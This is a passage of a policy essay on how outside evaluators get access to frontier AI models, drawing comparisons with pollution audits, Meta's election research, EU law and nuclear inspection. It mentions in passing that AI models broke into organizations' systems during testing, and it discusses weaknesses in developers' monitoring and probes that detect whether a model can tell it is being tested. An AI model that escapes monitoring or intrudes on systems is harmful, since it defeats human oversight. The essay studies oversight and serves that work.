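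The terms also fall short of the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions on access and redaction.

Still, Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had started the program with credible partners and valuable questions. The agreements improve on earlier practice. In early 2023, METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies, but Apollo can now explain publicly what it could not assess and how redactions affected its conclusions. Evaluators can also study how a model developed during training.

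Transluce will report what access it asked for and which requests OpenAI refused. A refusal would therefore expose OpenAI to public criticism, which it did not do when such requests were private. OpenAI must also let Transluce give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes to that committee. A finding about a model that OpenAI uses only internally would reach people with authority over the company, though not the public.

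Most of these gains let evaluators be more honest about the limits of their assessments. An evaluator who can say "OpenAI declined to confirm this" is in a much better position than one who must stay silent, but readers may still not learn whether a model is dangerous.

### The UK AI Security Institute's interrupted access

A partner can lose access even when it has a good relationship with the developer. Leading companies had voluntarily let the UK's AI Security Institute test models before release. On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior US official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were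 secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, which belongs to the government of a close American ally, saying that the model was available only to a group of American organizations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would also not get access to Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna, all launched on September 22. This was Anthropic's second such refusal within a month. METR, a private American nonprofit, however, tested Opus 5.5 before release and published a summary of its tests on launch day.

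On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had already reversed its request, so American developers could again give the institute early access without defying the White House, though the reversal did not oblige them to. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news and added that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to requests for comment.

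On December 1, the institute published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models broke into its hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. The institute ran the tests with the models' safeguards off, so it had regained deep access to at least some OpenAI models. But OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so the report's date does not show whether the institute received that model before the public did.

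The institute lost access because another government asked two companies to wait, and no law entitled it to the models. As far as the reports indicate, it had not leaked a secret or annoyed a developer. A few weeks' delay can matter a great deal for a test before release, because the developer may launch the model before the evaluator gets access. Having several trusted partners in different countries would reduce the damage from any one interruption, but only if the same request did not affect all of them.

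### How much bad news gets out

Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill have published unfavorable findings, which contradicts the strongest form of the critics' prediction, that they would publish only praise. How companies treated METR afterward also gives some evidence on whether they punish bad news. METR reported vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, and Anthropic let METR staff in in October. METR described the Hugging Face attack in August, and by November OpenAI had let METR test its monitoring and had agreed to another assessment.

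METR may have unusually little to fear from publishing criticism, however. It is well known, so a company that dropped it after a critical report would attract attention. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for these assessments, and in August METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. A small evaluator with one client would have more to fear. Even METR acknowledged that its relationships with companies had influenced what it wrote.

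Some of the published findings were also fairly easy for companies to accept. Companies could fix the vulnerabilities in their monitoring, and the attack on Hugging Face was already public when METR reported on it. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low in its reviews of Anthropic's 2025 and August 2026 reports, although its doubts about the early warning threshold in the second review came closer to being hard for a company to accept.

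A harder test would be a finding that nobody outside the company knew about, that the company could not quickly fix, and that gave it a strong reason to delay a profitable model. None of the METR and Apollo reports described here clearly contains one. This could be because the evaluators never found such a problem or because a company stopped them from publishing it.

Suppose the public can read ten reports, four of them seriously critical. If evaluators published everything, 40 percent of their assessments found serious problems. But if half of the critical assessments never appeared, evaluators found serious problems in 8 of 14, or 57 percent. Readers would see the same ten reports either way, so to tell the difference they need to know how many assessments began. The silent exit in METR's four-company project could have hidden that number.

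On this point, OpenAI's November agreements are better than the earlier arrangement. OpenAI and the evaluators announced the projects before the results were known, and Apollo said it would publish two reports. If one never appears, outsiders will know it is missing and can ask OpenAI and Apollo why.

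## Evidence from other fields on evaluators chosen by the company

Outsiders can rarely check an AI evaluator's report against a second measurement of the same model. Researchers did make this comparison for pollution auditors in India, whom the audited factories chose and paid. Meta's partnership with academics who studied the 2020 US election is another useful case. It had no second measurement, but it looks more like AI evaluation because Meta held the data and the academics took no fee.

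### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid a certified audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the factory's wastewater and smoke, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. The rules barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

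*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that these safeguards did not work. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but auditing a typical textile plant properly cost around 40,000. Many auditors were probably skipping some measurements. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

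Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 of them for the new system in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
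- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took measurements at a sample of factories under the old system. They found 56 percent of readings within the legal limits, while the auditors had reported about 85 percent. The false readings tended to fall just under the limit. For particles in smoke, 73 percent of the auditors' readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers'.

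The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, from 29 percentage points to about 5, but did not end them. Auditors in the new system still reported 39 percent of their particle readings as just under the limit, while the engineers found only 14 percent in that range.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system. The firms' reports therefore depended on who had hired them and whether anyone would check, and the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

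Factories also polluted less once their auditors reported more truthfully. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at factories in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limits barely changed.

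The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 percent of cases where a factory's reading was more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent where it was under one and a half times. A factory slightly over the limit was therefore unlikely to face either penalty after an honest report.

### Why no single change gets the credit

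Every factory in the new system got the same package of changes, so the experiment measured only their combined effect. The results could have been the same if the backchecks had caused the whole effect and the central fund none of it. To separate the effects, Duflo and colleagues would have needed a group of factories for each change, and 473 factories were too few for that.

The changes probably also depended on one another. If a central fund paid the auditors but factories still chose them, an auditor would still gain from a reputation for leniency. If the regulator assigned auditors but never checked their work, an auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the readings, or take a bribe.

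The accuracy bonus began a year after the other changes, so there is some separate evidence about its effect. When the bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump under the old system. But the researchers did not randomize the timing, so something else that changed that year may have contributed.

The evidence from Gujarat that changing auditors' incentives can make reports more honest supports the case for a central fund for AI evaluators. But it doesn't show that a fund would be enough if developers still chose their evaluators and nobody repeated the tests.

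### Meta's election partnership

In 2020, Meta, then called Facebook, invited outside academics to study how its platforms affected that year's US presidential election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic team. The founders of Social Science One, which builds partnerships between companies and academics, had recommended them to Meta, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Stroud and Tucker then chose 15 other academics to join them.

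The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. He sat in on 350 online meetings, interviewed 41 people and read drafts, emails and the project's governing documents. The account below of who controlled what comes from Wagner's interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, and from the terms given in Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*.

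| | Academics | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Took no pay from Meta | Paid for the study |
| Questions | Designed the studies | Refused to test newly invented features; could object on privacy or legal grounds |
| Data | Had no direct access to users' raw data, but could check code and watch analyses on a shared screen | Held the raw data, which its own researchers worked with |
| Order of papers | Agreed to it | Recommended finishing the experiments on its platforms first |
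| Publication | Lead authors had the final say on the text | Could not block a paper because of its findings |

The partnership gave the academics access that no outsider had had before. It let Nyhan and colleagues describe what American adults saw on Facebook, which then had 231 million monthly users in the United States. The typical user got about half of this content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and about 15 percent from sources with the opposite leaning.

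They also ran an experiment with 23,377 consenting users. For three months around the election, Facebook showed some of them fewer posts from like-minded sources, which cut the share of such posts from 54 percent to 36 percent. The change had no measurable effect on eight measures of political attitudes, including hostility toward the other party. The experiment could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, but it could not show what years of using Facebook had already done to people's opinions.

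Another experiment, led by Andrew Guess of Princeton, replaced Facebook's usual algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first. People spent less time on the site, but their political attitudes did not change substantially, according to the summary in *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). A later paper from the partnership, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, found no detectable effect from removing political ads for six weeks.

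Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, presented the first results as further evidence that the company's platforms did not by themselves cause harmful polarization. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* reported that some of the academics and the journal *Science* disagreed with this interpretation. Wagner thought some of Clegg's claims went beyond the evidence, and added that no serious researcher had blamed social media alone. Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out, but it waited after Stroud and Tucker objected.

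### "Independence by permission"

Wagner wrote in *Science* in 2023 that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the academics had "independence by permission" from Meta and future collaborations should not copy the arrangement. Meta, in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), described the same academics as having "full operational and intellectual independence". These descriptions are partly compatible, because Meta was talking about the academics' freedom to analyze and publish, whereas Wagner was also asking who had decided what they could analyze.

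In one of Wagner's examples, the academics asked Meta for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, one of the academics remarked that the data would have been useful, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have used network data. It turned out that another of the project's papers was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether Meta's researchers had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer what they knew.

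The order of the papers is a less obvious case. Meta's researchers told Wagner that they expected the platform experiments to have the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those first. There were good reasons for this, since experiments were quicker to analyze and more likely to get into a leading journal. But the first headlines were mostly reassuring for Meta, and a broader paper on what people saw on Facebook had to wait, even though its junior lead author needed it for tenure.

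An AI developer could shape the public record in the same way. Suppose it agrees to 16 tests of a new model, and its own research suggests that the model will do well on four of them. If it recommends starting with those four because they are the easiest to set up, the public may see only good results for a year, even though every result is correct and no evaluator has toned down its findings.

### The emergency changes to the feed

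Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that the experiment by Guess and colleagues compared the newest-first feed with an algorithm Meta had temporarily changed. Around the election, Meta had made 63 changes to its usual algorithm to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The paper by Guess and colleagues did not report these changes.

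The paper found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the algorithmic feed. Using other data, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent between November 3, 2020 and March 8, 2021, probably because of the emergency changes. That period included 51 of the experiment's 91 days.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Set the share of untrustworthy content in the newest-first feed at 100, which puts the algorithmic feed at 59.1. If the emergency changes cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24 percent on 51 of the 91 days and did not affect the other feed, the usual algorithm would have scored:

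59.1 ÷ (40/91 + 0.76 × 51/91) ≈ 68

The difference between the feeds would then have been about 32 percent instead of 41 percent. The usual algorithm would still have shown people less untrustworthy content, but its advantage would have been smaller than the paper suggested. The two teams measured untrustworthiness differently, so this estimate is only an illustration.

The original researchers replied that they had compared the newest-first feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and that readers should not extend the results to other periods. They stood by their overall conclusions and noted that they had warned in the paper that a different algorithm might have given different results. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reported these replies, along with Meta's statement that it had been open about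 the emergency measures. Wagner said Facebook had announced the measures publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

Bagchi and colleagues were concerned that a company could change its algorithms to influence a study, because experimenters register their plans in advance while platforms do not register changes to their algorithms. They did not show that Meta had made its changes for this reason. They also relied on data from Meta, which by 2024 had not updated it for two years.

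The same thing could easily happen in an AI evaluation. After an incident, a developer might have staff review every alert from its monitoring system for a month. An evaluator who visited that month could accurately report that the monitoring worked well. The developer could then go back to reviewing one alert in ten. To interpret the report, readers would need to know what the developer had changed before, during and after the visit.

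### Bias without dishonest evaluators

In both Gujarat and the Meta project, the company's choices affected what the public or the regulator learned. A factory in Gujarat could choose a lenient auditor, and Meta could decide which data to share and suggest which papers to finish first. The auditors in Gujarat falsified readings, but nobody has accused the academics in the Meta project of anything similar.

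Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company has influenced researchers or chosen ones who already suited it. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that research with ties to industry favored some topics over others, but could not establish whether the ties had changed what scientists studied or companies had supported scientists whose interests already suited them. Asking the researchers whether the company had pressured them would not settle the matter, because they could all truthfully say no even if the company had chosen them for their interests.

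*Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* (Heiss and Freiling, 2026) argues that platforms' control over data makes this problem worse in social media research than in other industries. Scientists who distrust a food company's research can buy the food and test it, but to check Meta's research they usually have to ask Meta for the data, unless a law such as the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to provide it.

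Refusing to cooperate with Meta would also have had a drawback, because the academics could not have changed the feeds of thousands of consenting users and linked what they saw to surveys of their opinions. It took several years for others to find a partial substitute. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X without the company's help. They found that changing how much hostile political content people saw affected how they felt about the other party.

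The Meta studies could still be right, because that result came from a different platform, a different period and a different change to the feed. Tucker, who had co-led the academics in the Meta project, welcomed the new method in a commentary with Jenny Allen, *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2025). They wrote that experiments like these generally need a platform's cooperation, which platforms rarely give.

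### How far the comparison with AI holds

The 80 percent fall in false reports is not an estimate of how similar reforms would affect AI evaluation. Dozens of audit firms in Gujarat competed on price for routine work that the regulator barely read. AI evaluators are few and well known, and METR has published criticism of the companies it works with. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in a concentrated market may have more reason to protect their reputations, but add that in the United States this incentive has not kept reports reliable without a regulator's oversight.

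The backchecks are the hardest part of the experiment to copy. An engineer can return to a factory ten days later and measure the same pollutants with the same method. A second evaluator can't repeat a test on an unreleased model unless the developer agrees, and the public may never get that version. Technically, though, a saved checkpoint is easier to remeasure than a factory, because it stays exactly the same while a factory's emissions vary from day to day. A developer could keep every checkpoint an evaluator tested and let a second evaluator, chosen by someone else, repeat a random fifth of the tests.

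Such checks would work well for tests with a numerical score. They would help less with a judgment that the risk of losing control of a model is low, because two careful evaluators may disagree about it and no instrument can show which is right.

Central payment would change little for an evaluator like METR, which takes no fee for its assessments of loss-of-control risk but still hopes to be given access again. Random assignment would do more, because a factory in the new system could not dismiss its auditor, and an AI developer under the same rule could not punish a critical report by choosing another evaluator the next year. But the experiment did not test whether staff would speak candidly to an evaluator their company had not chosen, since an engineer can measure wastewater without the staff's trust. An AI evaluator also needs time to learn how a company works, and Duflo and colleagues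 suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need such time.

The fall in pollution depended on a regulator that could close factories. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off power or water to about one in ten of the factories in the sample. Even an honest report on an AI model may change little if nobody with authority over the developer has to act on it.

Meta's partnership is the closer parallel for evaluators who take no fee. Its terms gave the academics more freedom to publish than Apollo and Transluce have under OpenAI's embedded-evaluator pilot. Meta could not block findings, while OpenAI can ask the two evaluators to remove confidential evidence. Some AI evaluators have better access, because they can examine models and internal records themselves, whereas the academics depended on Meta's researchers for the raw data. But the academics had less to lose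 by annoying Meta than an evaluator whose work depends on returning to the same few companies, because they had university jobs and were working on a single project.

AI developers could also give an observer the role that Wagner played. An observer who attended the meetings between a developer and its evaluators could report which requests the developer refused, who proposed the order of the tests, and what changed during testing. The observer would not need access to the model's weights, so this would add little risk of theft.

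## Whether law or technology can replace trust

The factories in Gujarat had to accept the auditor the researchers assigned, even if they didn't trust that person. The European Union has had a comparable power over AI developers since August 2026. Engineers are also designing machines that would let an outsider study a model without being able to take it away. If either approach works, someone the developer did not choose could get deep access, so such access would not require a trusted relationship.

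### Article 92 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, including the large language models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises their developers and usually starts by asking for information. *Article 92*, which the Commission publishes online, also allows the office to evaluate a model itself. It may do so to check whether a developer is complying with the Act when the information it has received is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The office must state its reasons and set a deadline for access.

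Article 92 mentions access through an API (the channel through which other software queries a model) or by further technical means, "including source code". Source code is the program that trains or runs a model and does not contain the weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) fills this gap by allowing the Commission to demand the weights, access to the servers hosting the model, the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs, and every level of access the developer's employees have. The developer must also remove technical obstacles that would materially impede the evaluation.

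The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It can choose members of the scientific panel directly, invite applications, or keep a standing list. Before appointing experts, it checks their security practices and considers whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It also considers any contracts they have had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must keep business secrets confidential. A developer may object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

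| | OpenAI's pilot for embedded evaluators | Article 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | OpenAI, which also approves the staff Transluce sends | The Commission, after which the developer may object |
| Who decides how deep the access goes | OpenAI | The Commission, within what the evaluation needs |
| What happens if the developer refuses | Transluce can report the refusal | The Commission can fine the developer |

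The fine can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of $40 billion, the maximum would be $1.2 billion. A developer that expected to lose more than that by revealing its secrets in an inspection might prefer to pay the fine. But the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

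So far the Commission has only requested information. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had broken into other organizations' systems. It later asked how many incidents there had been and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). On December 6, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could open in December or January, but that a spokesperson had told Bloomberg the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. By then the Commission had not announced any evaluation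 under Article 92.

Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urge the EU to move faster and follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The groups point out that the Act's most demanding obligations are based on developers' own declarations, and want the EU to build the capacity to check them.

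It is unclear whether the power covers the models outsiders know least about. The Act exempts research, and the break-ins happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but Stanciuc notes that legal experts had questioned this in October. If those experts' doubts are justified, the Commission could demand the weights of a model sold in Europe but might have no right to examine one used only internally, such as the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face attack.

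Article 92 also does not require the Commission to publish what it finds. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission has the final say over what is confidential. The developer may have to justify each claim of secrecy and give a non-confidential description of what it has blacked out. The Commission can overrule a claim, after at least a week's notice, if the information is not a business secret or if there is an overriding interest in disclosure. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter did not say who should settle such disputes; under these rules, a regulator would. Outside such proceedings, the Commission could learn a lot from an Article 92 evaluation without the public learning anything.

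### Evaluators under the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice is a more routine way to bring in outsiders. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test any of their models that pose systemic risks, in addition to their own tests.

The code does not require outside evaluators for a given risk if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. A developer may also proceed without them if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

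The developer still chooses the evaluator, so the code relies on trust more than Article 92 does. The AI Office is trying to limit that choice. In July 2026, it presented 19 organizations with a plan to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence".

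Strict scoring of evaluators could have the perverse effect of reducing outside testing. Suppose 12 organizations can test a model for dangerous cyber abilities, but only three meet the new standard and all three are busy. A developer could then truthfully report that no qualified evaluator was available and release the model without an outside test. The AI Office could reduce this risk by training and funding more evaluators before it raises the standard.

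The office is now considering embedded evaluators too. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a workshop for January 2027 on questions that OpenAI and its evaluators have so far settled in private, including when a developer may redact or delay a report and how to resolve disputes over an evaluation's scope. It also raises the question of whether a regulator should grade the evaluators. If the office adopts firm answers, a small evaluator could cite a public standard instead of bargaining with a much larger company.

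### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, outside researchers can apply to a national regulator for non-public data from a platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks to the EU or how platforms reduce them. The regulator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organization, is independent of commercial interests, discloses who funds the work and can keep the data secure. If the researcher passes, the regulator orders the platform to provide the data. The AI Act has no comparable procedure through which a university researcher could apply to study a model.

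The platform has 15 days to ask for changes to the request, and can do so only if it does not have the data or if sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request. In the 2020 election project, Meta could refuse to give academics its data on who follows whom. Under Article 40, it would have to justify the refusal to a regulator and offer an alternative. Researchers must publish their results free of charge.

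The right took more than two years to become usable. The Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, but the detailed rules on non-public data took effect only on October 29, 2025. By December 2026, researchers had been able to use the procedure for 13 months, which is little time to win approval, obtain data and publish a paper.

The Commission was also slow to enforce a weaker right, researchers' access to data that is already public. It opened a case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later, partly for obstructing that access. An AI developer may replace a model within months, so an AI version of Article 40 would need much shorter deadlines, or a duty to keep old checkpoints that researchers could still examine after a dispute.

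### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Compelled access is routine at US nuclear power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at reactors since the late 1970s. Its rules have long required a plant's owner to give inspectors office space and the same immediate access as a regular employee, as long as they identify themselves and follow the site's security and radiation rules. Plant staff are not allowed to warn one another that an inspector is coming.

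The owner does not have to trust the inspector personally, because there are other safeguards. The inspector has passed a federal background check and holds a security clearance. A federal employee who leaks a company's trade secrets can lose the job and go to prison for up to a year. The government pays the inspector's salary and recovers most of the cost through fees on the industry, so an owner cannot save money by choosing a more lenient inspector. If the owner breaks the rules, the NRC can fine the owner or order the reactor shut down.

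Forcing a company to admit inspectors does not guarantee that they will find a problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to contain the high-pressure water. Resident inspectors had worked at the site while the damage grew. The plant's operator later admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the lid's condition, and it paid $28 million to settle the criminal case. The law gave inspectors access to the plant and punished the company after the deception was discovered, but it did not make the staff honest.

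AI evaluators would have a harder job than nuclear inspectors in some ways. A nuclear inspector checks a plant against its license and detailed technical limits, but there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. American nuclear operators also share a lot of safety information with each other, and one plant gains little from learning another's procedures. AI developers compete over training methods, which an inspector could remember after leaving. Developers therefore have a stronger case for waiting periods between inspectors' jobs, but not for a veto over who inspects them.

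### Vetting by the state

A supporter of trusted partnerships could say that all of these systems still vet people before giving them deep access. The Commission checks an expert's security and independence, a national regulator approves each researcher, and the NRC investigates its inspectors' backgrounds. On this view, law has only extended the trusted relationship to include the state.

This is right about vetting, but it gives up the developer's control over the evaluator, and that control is the critics' main objection. An expert whom the Commission appoints under Article 92 does not need the developer's approval to return the next year.

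That expert may want the Commission's approval instead. A regulator can have its own reasons to prefer a mild report, such as trade talks with Washington or embarrassment at having missed a problem. The Commission's rules account for part of this risk by listing an expert's previous appointments by the Commission among the factors in judging independence. State control can also interrupt access for reasons unrelated to the evaluator, as the UK's AI Security Institute found when the White House asked developers to hold back their models.

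States and developers also draw on many of the same people. The European Commission's published list of scientific panel members includes Miles Brundage and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which is one of OpenAI's partners. Members serve in a personal capacity and sign a confidentiality declaration. If the Commission wanted to send Hobbhahn into OpenAI, it would have to consider Apollo's contract with the company. That would be a reasonable precaution, but there are so few experienced evaluators that each exclusion makes the work harder to staff. Legislators can change who appoints evaluators much faster than anyone can train new ones.

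### A secure evaluation, step by step

Technology could reduce how much anyone has to trust the evaluator. Most current proposals rely on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator should be unable to read. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can tell when someone is testing it. A secure evaluation could work like this:

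1. The developer encrypts the weights and loads them onto the protected hardware.
2. The chip produces a signed report of exactly which software it is running, a process called attestation. The developer compares this with the software both sides have reviewed, and only then releases the key that decrypts the weights.
3. The evaluator submits an analysis. It asks the machine to record the model's activations on 10,000 prompts, half of them from tests and half from ordinary use, and to train a probe to tell the two halves apart. The software accepts only agreed kinds of analysis, so a request to copy the weights would fail.
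4. The analysis runs inside the protected hardware, and the raw activations stay there.
5. A filter checks the results, records them in a log and releases only what the two sides agreed on, such as the probe's accuracy.

If the probe were right on 95 percent of new prompts, the evaluator would have good evidence, without seeing any of the model's weights, that the model represents the difference between tests and ordinary use.

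*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, by Tlaie and Farrell (2025), calls this kind of access "de facto white-box", meaning an evaluator can run any process on a model without copying it. Tlaie and Farrell considered trusted execution environments the most promising way to protect the weights, but did not know whether the hardware could handle models with billions of them. They would have preferred evaluators to work at the developer's site, but thought this would be hard to arrange across borders without an international authority like the one for nuclear energy. By late 2026, developers had let some evaluators into their offices, but only voluntarily.

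*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, gives a more favorable assessment of the hardware, calling it ready for production use. Its design adds a standard interface for studying a model's internals and a controlled way to take results out. It describes three ways to arrange such a facility, each dividing trust differently among those involved. But nobody has yet built and tested the interface, so the proposal recommends a pilot facility.

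### How much could leak out

Limiting the size of the results strongly protects the weights. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about one terabyte at one byte per parameter. If the filter released no more than 10 megabytes a day to each evaluator, one who got the weights past it would need about 274 years to copy them. Even 200 evaluators working together would need 500 days, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model and noticed the pattern.

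Small secrets are much harder to protect. At the last step of its calculation, a language model turns an internal list of d numbers, called h, into a score for each possible token by multiplying it by a fixed matrix W:

z = Wh

Here z is the list of scores, which might have 100,000 entries. If d is 8,000, at most 8,000 such lists can be independent, because every other list is a combination of them. Someone who collects 10,000 lists and counts the independent ones learns d, which is part of the model's architecture. An evaluator could do the counting inside the protected hardware and release only the answer, a four-digit number. No limit on output size would stop that, so someone has to check what each analysis does as well as how much it releases.

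Carlini and colleagues used this attack in 2024 to recover the entire final matrix of two older OpenAI models through the public API, for less than $20. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) suggests that legal agreements with evaluators could address the risk, and that developers might eventually be able to detect such attacks automatically from the pattern of queries. But a developer who uses a legal agreement still relies partly on the evaluator's promise.

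The hardware can leak as well. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that someone with physical access to a server could use equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from the protected environments of Intel and AMD processors. With those keys, an attacker could forge attestation reports, including for Nvidia chips that AI models run on. If the server is in the developer's data center, the evaluator has to trust the developer not to extract the keys. If the evaluator hosts it, the developer has to trust the evaluator. Moving the server to a guarded site run by a neutral organization would help both, but they would then have to trust that organization.

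Protected hardware also does little to contain a capable agent. The AI Security Institute would have needed tighter network controls and monitoring in July 2026 even if it had used the most secure chips.

### Prototypes and frontier models

Researchers have tested parts of this system on fairly large models, but usually one part at a time.

In 2024, Zhu and colleagues measured how much Nvidia's protected mode slowed down language models on a single chip. The largest model they tested had 70 billion parameters and was compressed. The slowdown was below 7 percent for most typical queries and almost zero for larger models and longer texts, so speed is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. However, the tests covered ordinary use of a model, without a filter to release useful findings and hold back trade secrets. A frontier model also runs on many chips at once, so the connections between them need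 protection.

Other researchers have studied the internals of much larger models remotely. Tlaie and Farrell cite the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service that lets people run experiments on models hosted elsewhere. It has offered a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, which shows that remote experiments can work at this size. But anyone can download that model, so the service doesn't show that remote experiments can protect secret weights.

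Cryptography could reduce the need to trust a chip, but it is much slower. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a model produced a certain result without revealing the weights. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. Looking for a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 attempts could take 3,000 runs, and proving them at 15 minutes each would take about a month on one machine. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, is even less practical. Tlaie and Farrell considered it far from ready for modern language models.

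| Method | Largest test described here | Cost | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected hardware | 70 billion parameters, compressed, on one chip | Usually less than 7 percent slower | Physical attacks, small secrets in the results, an untested interface |
| Remote study of internals | 405 billion parameters | Large shared servers | Protecting secret weights |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | 13 billion parameters | Up to 15 minutes per run | Speed, and hiding the test from the developer |

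None of these tests gave an outsider access to the internals of a leading developer's best model while protecting its weights, so the proposal for a pilot facility is sensible. The pilot could start with an open model, since a leak would do no harm. Attackers could spend several months trying to extract the weights or the architecture, and the results would give developers better evidence about the risk than either side has now.

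### The evaluator's secrets

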